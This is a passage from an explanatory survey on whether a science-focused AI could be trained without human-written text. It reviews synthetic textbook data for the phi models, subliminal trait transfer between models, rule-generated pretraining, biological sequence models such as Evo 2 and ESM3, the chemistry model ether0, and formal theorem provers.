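For the third check, a separate team wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the solutions with partial credit. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, whereas phi-1 had led by 17 points on HumanEval. StarCoder also overtook the smaller phi model. These results contradict Gunasekar and colleagues' claims that phi-1 scored significantly higher and that the ranking matches HumanEval's. The five models that had not trained on the exercises all scored 6 to 17 points higher than on HumanEval, while the two that had trained on them gained at most one point. phi-1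 seems to have learned a good deal from the exercises that applies specifically to problems like HumanEval's.

It is still impressive that phi-1 matched a model 12 times its size. Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that it specialises in Python, knows little about less common software libraries and does much worse when a prompt contains grammatical mistakes. They write that none of these limits seems fundamental, though they don't know how much larger the model or dataset would have to be to overcome them. They also found that training on the exercises made phi-1 better at using libraries the exercises did not cover, such as one for writing games.

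### What changed by phi-4

Most of phi-1's pretraining data was still human-written code. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes a general model with 14 billion parameters, trained on a mostly synthetic mixture of about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
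| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Papers, books, forums and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

phi-1's teacher had worked from a topic and an audience, or from a function name. For phi-4, the process usually began with a "seed", a passage or question that a person had written. The team picked passages from web pages, books and code for their educational value, and a language model turned them into exercises, discussions or worked arguments. The model then criticised and revised its own drafts. For some of the code, the process ran backwards, with the model writing a task description to fit an existing program.

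The team also collected questions from websites and forums and had a model answer each one several times. They considered a question too easy if all the answers agreed, and too hard or too vague if none did. For the remaining questions, they took the most common answer as correct.

Abdin and colleagues report that small errors in a human-written seed text could badly damage the documents a model derived from it. They also found that questions written by people were substantially more useful than synthetic ones.

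phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on two of the tests below. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and PhiBench is Microsoft's own collection of problems, which the phi team wrote from scratch.

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 84.8 |
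| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0 | 39.4 |

A student model can outperform its teacher if something other than the teacher checks the answers. During phi-4's post-training, the team sampled many solutions to problems with known answers, looked for single tokens that sharply changed the chance of success, and trained the model to prefer the tokens that raised it. Phi-4 scored 47.3 on GPQA before this stage, below GPT-4o, and 53.6 afterwards.

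The evidence against contamination is much stronger this time. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had collected the training data. phi-4 outscored much larger models, not counting those that write long chains of reasoning, so its skill at competition mathematics seems real. But that skill doesn't seem to extend to all technical tasks. On PhiBench, which includes debugging code and finding errors in proofs, phi-4 scored 16 points below its teacher, even though the team had used PhiBench to guide phi-4's development.

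Abdin and colleagues dispute the SimpleQA result because they trained phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which lowered its score. But they accept that phi-4 invents facts, including whole biographies for plausible-sounding names, and that it follows detailed instructions poorly. They blame the trouble with instructions partly on synthetic data that concentrated on questions and reasoning, and they expect better-targeted data to fix it.

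### Human data at one remove

GPT-3.5 could explain a matrix in the synthetic textbooks used to train phi-1 because its training data included many human explanations. The textbooks reproduce its choice of examples, its assumptions about what beginners find hard, and its mistakes. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed a high error rate in its output. One exercise in their paper is based on a game in which a player guesses the letters of a word, so even a Python exercise can include some human culture.

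The phi-4 team intended some of this. Their filter for web pages favoured science more than they wanted, so they built a separate process to bring back good pages on art, history, travel and entertainment. They also argue that rewriting a forum post in the style of a language model makes its facts easier for the student model to use. The rewriting removes the forum's style but keeps what people said.

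*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes 191 billion tokens of synthetic science and technology lessons in 19 fields. When a student model answers a question wrongly, a teacher model diagnoses the likely misconception and writes a correction. The teacher model probably learned to diagnose misconceptions from human teaching.

How much a student model learns about people presumably depends on the subject of the textbooks. Textbooks only about tensor algebra will reveal less than dialogues. A developer could also delete references to human behaviour, but that might not be enough to keep the student from learning about people.

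### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model was told to love owls and then generated sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a student model also preferred owls. The effect also appeared with program code and written reasoning, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait.

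Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely required teacher and student to start from the same base model, with the same trained parameters. They propose that when the two share a starting point, a training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student towards the teacher in other respects. A student that starts from different parameters need not move in the same direction.

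Later experiments mostly support this condition, but as a matter of degree. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting parameters, training data, size and architecture of small models, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students were more likely than any control to name the teacher's favourite animal, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. With different starting parameters and a different order of training data, 19% were, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

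*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) similarly reports that a Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent. Models can pass on skills this way as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters passed on part of that skill through its answers to ordinary instructions, but a student from a different base model gained nothing.

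Most of these experiments fine-tuned an existing model through a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

phi-1 did not share a base model with GPT-3.5, and a STEM AI trained from scratch would not share one with its teacher either. Transfer through something like number sequences should therefore be weak. Textbooks are a different matter, because they are written in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered prose. A filter that removes every mention of people may therefore leave some of the teacher's attitudes behind. These experiments transferred simple planted traits, though,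 and a fondness for cats is a long way from a working model of human psychology.

### Mixing synthetic and natural text

phi-4's developers chose to keep some ordinary web text, and larger experiments suggest why. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter general model produced the synthetic text. It either wrote textbook chapters on topics from the web or rephrased existing web pages, as polished prose or as questions and answers.

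The table compares each mixture with unfiltered web text alone, for models with a billion parameters.

| Training data | Result |
|---|---|
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets |
| Two thirds rephrased, one third web | About as good |
| Rephrased text only | No faster than web text |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
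| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Notably worse |

A finer search put the best share of rephrased text at about 30% for larger runs. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. The speed-up covers only training the student model, not generating the text. The baseline was unfiltered web pages, so some of the benefit of rephrasing may come from cleaning up bad pages.

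The more important limitation for a STEM AI is that Kang and colleagues measured loss on English text and deliberately left out code and mathematics. A model trained only on textbooks will be worse at predicting other kinds of English, which a STEM AI may not need to do.

Microsoft researchers tested skills that matter more for scientific AI. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic data, with over 20 passes through each source. It scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH than the earlier phi-3-medium, which had also trained on web pages. But it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and invented facts more often. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the model trailed phi-3-medium by 7.7 points on TriviaQA and led it by 8.1 on MATH. The synthetic data included newer sources than phi-3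 had used, so dropping web pages doesn't explain all of the gains.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports results for phi-1.5, a small successor to phi-1. The version trained without web data did about as well as existing models several times its size. Adding filtered web data improved its mathematics and coding somewhat, whereas in phi-4's development, web data mainly helped general knowledge. The synthetic data improved a good deal between the two models, which may explain the difference.

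A model trained only on good synthetic data can be strong at mathematics and coding. It is weakest at factual knowledge, and how much this harms a scientific system depends on which facts are missing. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, so its results can't show whether the model trained on synthetic data also lacked facts about chemistry.

### Data from rules

A program can also generate training data from fixed rules, without a language model. This data would satisfy even the ban on all human-generated data. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested such data as a short warm-up before ordinary pretraining.

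The main warm-up data were strings of brackets in which several kinds of pair overlap, so the model has to match each closing bracket to its opening one. Other warm-up data came from cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. The models had 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and each warm-up lasted only 500 training steps.

A warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four pretraining mixtures. The tests covered reading, science questions, common sense and word prediction. A warm-up of the same length on ordinary text made little difference. In one long run with 3 billion parameters, the model with the bracket warm-up scored slightly higher after 63 billion tokens than the model without it after 84 billion. The warm-up used about 1% of the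 pretraining compute and saved at least 21 billion tokens.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that training on brackets made models better at finding and copying something from earlier in a long text, which bracket matching also requires. It did not consistently improve their grammar, although earlier researchers had thought that brackets gave a model a head start on grammar. Cellular automata helped about as much as brackets. A task that only required the model to remember which symbols had already appeared lowered the average by 7.2 points.

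But the benefit almost vanished when the training data was close to what a STEM AI would use. Removing general web text from one mixture, which left 82% code and 18% mathematics, reduced the gain from brackets from 1.9 points to 0.2. Raising the share of mathematics while keeping most of the web text had no such effect. There was only one run of each kind, and the tests did not include programming or advanced mathematics, so brackets might still help with those. Even at its best, the method made ordinary pretraining slightly more efficient and did not replace it.

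### Without a general teacher

If a developer isn't allowed to use any general model, the easiest part of phi-1 to keep is the selection of good code. Gunasekar and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings only to avoid having people label 100,000 samples. Their classifier also relied on an existing code model, but a model trained only on code could probably replace it.

Replacing the exercises would be expensive but possible at phi-1's scale. If a programmer needed ten minutes for each one, 880,000 exercises would take about 80 years of full-time work, which a large company could divide among a few hundred people. phi-4's synthetic data are far beyond this. At three quarters of a word per token, 290 billion tokens would fill over 2 million books of 100,000 words each. The developer could still use existing textbooks and problem collections, if the exclusion allows them, and the phi-4 team's preference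 for human questions suggests that these would be valuable. (Automatic translation of written problems into a formal language could supply more exercises, but it too starts from human text.)

A science-only model could also write lessons for its successor. It could check programs by running them and mathematical answers by comparing repeated attempts, as the phi-4 team did, and neither check requires a general model. It might not need to be very large. Kang and colleagues found that text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter model was better for training than text rephrased by a 3-billion-parameter one, and that a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement. However, all three were general models that had been trained on many clear explanations. A science-only model would have to learn to explain from papers, code and whatever textbooks its developers allowed.

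## Text in models of molecules, proteins and genomes

Biology supplies a great deal of training data that no person or AI model had to write. DNA sequences use an alphabet of four letters and protein sequences one of about twenty, so the methods that teach a model to predict English also work on genomes and proteins. Some of the resulting models train only on biological data and others also train on text, so comparing them gives some idea of what the text contributes.

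### Evo 2, a model of DNA

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on DNA. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter, from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. Its training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6ND estimate, roughly seven times as many as the largest Galactica model's.

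To judge a mutation, researchers give Evo 2 a stretch of 8,192 letters with and without the change, and compute

score = ln p(mutated sequence) − ln p(original sequence)

A very negative score suggests that the mutation is harmful, because evolution tends to remove harmful mutations. The method needs no examples of harmful mutations. Brixi and colleagues tested it on ClinVar, a database of human variants that experts have classified as harmful or harmless.

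| Type of variant | Variants tested | Evo 2's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single-letter changes in DNA that codes for proteins | 14,319 | Fourth |
| Insertions, deletions and similar changes in coding DNA | 1,236 | First |
| Single-letter changes in noncoding DNA | 34,761 | First |
| Insertions, deletions and similar changes in noncoding DNA | 3,894 | First |

AlphaMissense, ESM-1b and GPN-MSA, the three models ahead of Evo 2 in the first row, also use no English text. ESM-1b was trained on 250 million protein sequences, according to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*, and GPN-MSA compares the genomes of many species. So Evo 2's weakness here seems to come from how it uses biological data, not from a lack of text.

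Evo 2 did less well in an independent test. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the 7-billion-parameter version on variants of ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood vessel disorder. On the 39 variants used to compare methods, Evo 2 ranked a harmful variant above a harmless one 70.8% of the time, compared with 93.5% for AlphaMissense. The test covered only one gene and used the smaller model, but *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* also warns that models used in this way often do worse than methods based on evolutionary comparisons when variants are rare or matter only in certain cells.

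Evo 2 is much better at identifying damaging variants when it has some labelled examples. Brixi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. On held-out variants, the classifier ranked a damaging variant above a functional one 95% of the time. The labels came from laboratory measurements, so even this step required no text.

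The model can also write DNA. Given 3,000 letters of human mitochondrial DNA, it produced sequences of 16,000 letters in which annotation software found the expected numbers of genes. These checks were computational, and a plausible sequence might still fail in a cell. (Evo 1.5, an earlier model trained on the DNA of microbes and the viruses that infect them, is the subject of *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*.)

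Brixi and colleagues deliberately excluded the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. The model then predicted such genomes poorly. Its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses, and its attempts to complete viral proteins were essentially random. Training on nine trillion letters of other DNA did not make up for the omission, so transfer can fail even between closely related kinds of data.

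This model is not quite "DNA only". The first stage of training gave extra weight to regions around genes, which someone had to locate first. *Poisoning the Genome* notes that part of the training data also has evolutionary lineage tags among the DNA letters. A ban on natural language would probably allow both, but a strict ban on human-generated data would not.

### ESM3's function labels

ESM3 is a protein model trained on sequences, three-dimensional structures and labels for protein function. Its training task was to predict hidden parts of a protein from the rest. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* describes the model's best-known result, a new green fluorescent protein that glowed in the laboratory even though only 58% of its sequence matched its closest known relative.

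The function labels are human annotation. A biologist had to find out what a protein does, and someone had to describe it in words, before software could copy the label to similar proteins. Replacing each label with an arbitrary number would remove the English but keep the information that people discovered. This kind of human input seems fairly harmless for a STEM AI, since a list of enzyme functions contains almost nothing about how people think or behave.

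ESM3 also learned from structures and an enormous number of sequences, so the glowing protein does not show how much the labels contributed. Extra kinds of data also don't improve a model at everything. *Do protein language models learn phylogeny?* compared models' representations of proteins with evolutionary models. In one version of the test, ESM2, which learned only from sequences, had high overlap with the evolutionary models in 29.9% of protein groups, and ESM3 did in 22.1%. But in another pair of models, the one that also used structure did slightly better.

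### Written descriptions of proteins

In *ProtST*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested the value of text more directly. They further trained three existing protein models on 553,052 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database with high-quality human annotation. Each protein came with a written description that gave its name and, where known, its function, location in the cell and family.

A second model, PubMedBERT, turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The protein model learned to give each sequence a vector close to that of its own description. For a batch of M proteins, with sequence vectors sᵢ and text vectors tᵢ, half of the alignment loss is

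−(1/2M) Σᵢ ln [ exp(sᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right description for protein i from all those in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the model distinguishes between them. The other half matches descriptions to proteins. In two further tasks, the model had to fill in hidden parts of the sequence. One task gave it only the rest of the sequence, and the other also gave it the description with some words hidden.

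The table compares two of the protein models before and after this training. Every model was then fine-tuned on each test. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | ESM-1b | ESM-1b with text | ESM-2 | ESM-2 with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location in the cell (accuracy) | 78.1% | 78.7% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| Effects of mutations (average correlation) | 0.740 | 0.772 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Type of enzyme (F-score) | 0.869 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.878 |
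| Biological process (F-score) | 0.452 | 0.480 | 0.472 | 0.482 |

ESM-2 did better with text on all 24 of the paper's main measures, but most of the gains were small, and each result comes from a single random seed. In three of the four rows, switching from ESM-1b to the newer ESM-2 without text gained at least half as much as adding text to ESM-1b.

The gain was larger on ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory measurements of mutations, where the models were not fine-tuned for the task. Training with text raised ESM-1b's correlation with the measurements from 0.358 to 0.412. But GEMME, which compares the aligned sequences of related proteins and uses no text, reached 0.459, and combining it with the text-trained model gave 0.464. Most of what the descriptions added for predicting the effects of mutations was therefore also available from more sequences.

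Even these gains may not all come from text, because the original ESM models had no extra training on Swiss-Prot, whose proteins are better studied than most. Xu and colleagues removed each of the three training tasks in turn, and performance usually fell a little, but they never removed both text tasks together. A fair control would have been a model trained further on the same proteins without their descriptions.

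Xu and colleagues also tried TrEMBL, which has over 200 million proteins with descriptions generated by software. The smaller, human-annotated collection gave slightly better results, with an average correlation of 0.772 on mutations compared with 0.762 for TrEMBL.

ProtST relied entirely on PubMedBERT, a model trained only on PubMed, to process language. This suggests that biomedical English is enough, without any general web text, at least for short descriptions of proteins.

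### A general model learns chemistry

In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FutureHouse started with Mistral-Small-24B, a general language model with 24 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 640,730 chemistry problems. The resulting model, ether0, reasons in English and answers in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of letters and symbols.

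DeepSeek-R1, another general model, first attempted some of the problems. The team shortened R1's reasoning and used 14,021 of these attempts as starting examples. They kept the wrong answers because R1 got fewer than 1% right on many of the tasks. General pretraining had taught R1 to write chemical notation and try a sequence of steps, but evidently not how to solve these problems.

Seven copies of the model then practised different groups of tasks. For most problems, a program or a predictive model could check the answer, for example by counting the atoms in a proposed molecule. A single model learned from the successful attempts of all seven copies and then practised every task.

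For each problem, the training method samples several answers and compares each one's reward rᵢ with those of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely. If every answer to a problem is wrong, all the rewards are the same, so the model learns almost nothing from that problem. A model with random parameters would almost never write a valid molecule, so it could hardly start learning this way. It would first need ordinary training on problems with known solutions, and a science-only developer could supply that.

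ether0 beat the general models it was compared with, including OpenAI's o1, on every kind of task that required it to write a molecule or a reaction. It also beat four human contractors, who could use drawing software but not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions it was about level with o1, scoring 50.1% to o1's 52.2%. (All these rivals date from mid-2025 or earlier.)

Narayanan and colleagues do not report a version of ether0 trained without general pretraining. Their closest comparison is with the Molecular Transformer, a specialised model trained from scratch to predict the products of chemical reactions.

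| Model | General pretraining | Reactions in training | Correct products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ether0 | Yes | 46,000 | 70% |
| Molecular Transformer, original | No | Nearly 480,000 | 64.1% |
| Molecular Transformer, retrained | No | About 60,000 | Under 30% |

At face value, starting from a general model was worth more than 430,000 extra reactions, but ether0 is also far larger, learned by reinforcement learning and practised other chemistry problems, any of which could explain part of its lead. The apparent benefit of the general model resembles the effective data transferred from English to Python, which was also greatest when a large model had little data from the new field. The original Molecular Transformer came within six points of ether0 without any English, so a developer with enough reaction data might not need a general model for this task.

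The version that reasoned in English did better on most tasks than a second version trained on the same correct answers with the reasoning removed. Its advantage was largest when it had to construct a molecule with a given formula or given chemical groups. It had no clear advantage at completing a partial molecule or changing a molecule's solubility. Both versions had general pretraining, so this comparison measures the benefit of working through a problem in words, which a model might also learn from scientific text.

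### Information or an interface

Text can help a scientific model in two ways. It can supply facts that are missing from the other data, such as the result of an experiment on a protein. It can also let people ask the model for what they want, which may add no biological knowledge to the model.

ProtST gained some information from text. After training, it could sort proteins into ten locations in the cell by comparing each protein's vector with those of the location names, with no labelled examples for the task. This worked about as well as training ESM-1b on five labelled proteins for each location. The amount of information is modest, and some of it may have come straight from the training descriptions, many of which state a protein's location.

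In the same test, accuracy depended on how the label was worded, even though the model's knowledge of proteins stayed the same. When the label was just "Cytoplasm", accuracy was 25.7%. Putting the word in a short English sentence raised it to 36.2%, and copying the format of the training descriptions raised it to 43.5%. A classifier that needs no written question, trained on the full set of labelled proteins, reached 82%.

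Several models mix language and biological data more thoroughly. BioT5 and NatureLM are trained on text and sequences together, as Galactica was on a small scale, while C2S-Scale writes measurements of cells as text for Gemma, Google's family of open language models. In principle, such a model could use a gene's name to connect a measurement with everything it has read about that gene. A good score would not show how much that connection helps, because the model also uses text as its interface. Separating the two effects would require comparison with a matched model without the text.

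People can direct a biological model without using words. To design DNA, Brixi and colleagues generated many possible continuations of a sequence with Evo 2 and used other models to predict which parts of each would be accessible to a cell's machinery. They kept the continuations that best matched the pattern they wanted, then extended those. By choosing where the accessible regions fell, they wrote short messages in Morse code. The published version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), reports that laboratory experiments confirmed patterns designed this way. The method works for any goal that a program can score, but somebody has to write a new scoring program for each goal, whereas they can give a language model a new request in a sentence.

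Explanation depends more on language. Brixi and colleagues broke Evo 2's internal activity into 32,768 features and found some for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes and others for the boundaries of genes. The gene features also worked on the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data. But people supplied the explanations by comparing the features with existing annotations, so a feature for something no biologist has described would be much harder to recognise.

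ether0, in contrast, writes its own account. In one case it worked out the structure of a plant compound whose usual name it apparently did not know, and called it "quercetin-C" along the way. Chemists who reviewed its reasoning found it generally coherent. That makes its answers easier to check, although coherent reasoning may still leave out what actually produced the answer. Intensive training on chemistry also removed ether0's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions. It had still read the general text, so losing those skills does not mean that it lost what it knew about people.

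The evidence that text is needed is therefore weakest for predicting mutations and generating sequences, and strongest for taking requests and explaining results. A STEM AI meant to do research would have to do all four. Even so, ProtST suggests that a developer could build at least a simple written interface by training on scientific English.

### Frozen language models on other data

Training on language might also teach a model general ways to process sequences, which would help even when the words are irrelevant. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested this with GPT-2 in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*. They froze the parts that do most of the computation and trained only the input and output layers, the position markers and some small scaling parameters. For one image task, the trained parts made up 0.086% of the parameters. They did the same with models pretrained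 on images or on a simple memory task with strings of bits, and with models that had no pretraining.

| Model | Nested list operations | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, language | 38.4% | 98.0% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Frozen, images | 37.4% | 97.8% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Frozen, bit memory | 35.4% | 97.8% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Frozen, random | 34.3% | 91.7% | 61.7% | 9.3% |
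| Transformer, fully trained on the task | 38% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 9% |
| LSTM (an older design), fully trained on the task | 17.1% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 12% |

Language pretraining beat random parameters on all four tasks, so some of its benefit did transfer. The protein result looks the most relevant to biology, since the frozen language model beat a transformer trained on the task itself. But an LSTM with no training on English text scored only 0.7 points lower than the language model.

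Lu and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the comparison. Some of the fully trained models were smaller because large transformers were hard to train on such small datasets, and several of the results for fully trained models came from earlier papers. The team also adjusted the frozen model's training settings for the protein task but not for most of the others. None of the models was pretrained on a large collection of proteins, although this was already common. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on English is better than no pretraining when protein data are scarce, but not that it would improve a model like ESM-2, which was trained on a vast number of proteins.

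Language may not be the only source of these general methods. Training a model to remember bits worked almost as well as training it on language when the model was then applied to handwritten digits, and training on Yamaguchi and colleagues' bracket strings later gave language models a similar head start. Barnett's cat-genome result is no firmer evidence of transfer from English. Later work on time series, such as records of electricity use, raises a stronger doubt. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which three well-known forecasting systems were as accurate or more accurate after their language models were removed.

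### Models trained on measurements

The astrophysicist Shirley Ho, who leads Polymathic AI, thinks that scientific models should learn mainly from measurements and simulations. In *Building an AI Polymath* (2026), she argues that language models have learned the scientific literature but cannot reason from first principles about the physical world. Text describes only part of what a telescope or temperature sensor records, and discoveries may depend on the rest.

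Ho also expects training on measurements from one field to help a model in others. Fluids in a cell, an ocean and a star obey related laws, so a model that has learned about two of them should need less data to learn about the third. To test this, she suggests comparing a model trained on field A and then field B with one trained only on B, using the same compute. She reports that in small and medium-sized tests, adding data from biological fluids or oceans has already improved predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics.

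Her project has produced some working models, and Tompa's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* describes two from 2025. Walrus was trained on 15 terabytes of simulations and predicts the behaviour of fluids and fluidlike systems, from merging stars to moving colonies of bacteria. AION-1 was trained on telescope images and measurements of starlight, and can estimate a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation. Even the strictest exclusion would allow simulations and instrument readings, so these models come much closer to satisfying it than Galactica or ether0 do.

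But they do a narrower job than a STEM AI would have to. Predicting how a fluid will move is different from deciding which experiment to run next or writing a proof. Ho sets a higher target, a system with roughly the abilities of a talented undergraduate, and acknowledges that no such general scientific model exists yet.

Her plan still uses language. Datasets need notes on the instruments, calibration and physical assumptions behind them, which she would feed to the model as extra tokens. She would also have general language models search the scientific literature for datasets worth adding, though the scientific model itself might never be trained on those papers.

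ether0 is awkward for Ho's claim that language models cannot reason about physical phenomena, since it started as one and works out chemical structures in English. On the other hand, it became good at this only after practising on problems grounded in experiments, which supports her view that literature alone is not enough. Putting English in the place of field A in her proposed test would measure fairly directly what a science-only developer gives up. The results she reports come only from transfer between kinds of fluid.

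## Informal reasoning in formal theorem provers

Training ether0 required programs that could check its answers, and such programs cover only part of chemistry. Checking is far more complete in mathematics, where software can verify a proof line by line. A model can therefore learn from its own successful attempts without seeing how a person would have solved the problem. This makes mathematics the field where a STEM AI is most likely to manage without human explanations, yet many of the best provers also use informal reasoning (mathematical argument in ordinary language), and some get it from general models.

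### What a proof checker does

A proof assistant is a program in which people state theorems and write proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the user advances a proof with short commands called tactics. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", the user can use one tactic to assume that P and Q are both true and another to derive "Q and P" from that assumption. Together the tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a core program called the kernel checks that every part of it follows Lean's rules.

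*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train a prover called AlphaProof. The model receives the current goal as text and proposes a tactic, and Lean either rejects the tactic or returns a new goal. This continues until the proof is complete or time runs out. A valid proof counts equally whether or not a mathematician would write it, so the model does not need human proofs to imitate.

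The method is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. Every game of Go starts from the same position, but a prover needs a new theorem for each attempt. A checker can replace human proofs, but it cannot supply the theorems or verify that a formal statement matches the intended meaning of the original problem.

### GPT-f and LIME

OpenAI's GPT-f was an early test of how much ordinary text helps a prover. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained it on proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which every step substitutes expressions into an earlier theorem. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model can use the rule that if A = B and B = C then A = C, but it has to choose a middle expression itself, such as 4 + 1. Finding an expression that works is much harder than checking one.

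Polu and Sutskever varied the models' pretraining data before training them on Metamath. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each model proved.

| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 31.6% |
| General web text | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Web text, then code | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| Web text, then code and mathematics | 34.8% | 42.6% |

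General web text raised the larger model's score by 8.0 points and the smaller model's by only 3.4. The transfer law for Python would predict this, since the Metamath training set held only about a billion tokens. The mathematical stage then added 3.0 points to the larger model with 16 billion tokens, compared with 260 billion for the web text. The mathematics therefore added far more per token, although it might have added less without the web text first.

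The experiment does not show how well pretraining on mathematics alone would have worked, because the model with mathematical pretraining had already been trained on the web text. The gap between the last two rows is only about one point, which could easily be chance on 1,000 theorems, so it is weak evidence for Polu and Sutskever's inference that pretraining teaches more than syntax.

The models then learned from their own searches. Each model tried to prove the training theorems, and the next version trained on the proofs it had found and on which intermediate goals had turned out to be provable. Two rounds raised the smaller model's score from 34.8% to 40.7%, about as large a gain as all its pretraining had produced. Practice may therefore provide some of what a prover gets from text, though a model never trained on text might have gained less from these rounds.

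*LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) replaced text with puzzles about meaningless symbols. Each puzzle has a rule, such as A\*A + B = C, a list of substitutions, such as a for A, b for B and d+e for C, and the result, a\*a + b = d+e. The model is given two of the three and has to produce the third. Because the symbols change from puzzle to puzzle, the model can learn how substitution works but no mathematical facts.

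Pretraining a small model on these puzzles for two hours on a single graphics processor improved its results after later training on formal proofs. On a test that removes a step from a proof and asks the model to restore it, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.9%. Pretraining on Metamath proofs gave 23.1%, and pretraining on English-to-German translation gave 17.2%, worse than no pretraining. Each used 40 times as much compute as the puzzles. On another test, in which the model had to name a Lean lemma it had never seen, the puzzles raised accuracy from 15.8% to 29.8%.

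The translation result is weak evidence against the value of general text. Translating sentences is much narrower than general pretraining, and Wu and colleagues discarded what each model had learned about individual words before moving it to the proof data. The tests also measure single steps, not complete proofs. On Metamath steps, the model without pretraining already scored 67.7%, and pretraining on a mixture of the puzzles added only 1.4 points. However, LIME did find that rule-generated data helped models that had read no general text, whereas the bracket warm-up of Yamaguchi and colleagues did almost nothing without general web text.

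### Geometry without human proofs

AlphaGeometry is the clearest case of a strong prover whose language model learned from no human text. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the model with a symbolic engine that applies geometric rules and solves equations between angles, ratios and distances. The engine finds everything that follows from a diagram but cannot add anything to it.

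Many geometry proofs need an extra point. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides AB and AC also has two equal angles, it helps to add D, the midpoint of BC, because triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides. AlphaGeometry's language model suggests such points. The engine runs again after each suggestion until it reaches the conclusion or the search ends.

The team generated the training data in three steps:

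1. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams.
2. The engine deduced what it could from each one.
3. For each conclusion, the program traced the argument backwards to find the points it depended on. Points that the proof used but the statement did not mention became examples of useful extra points.

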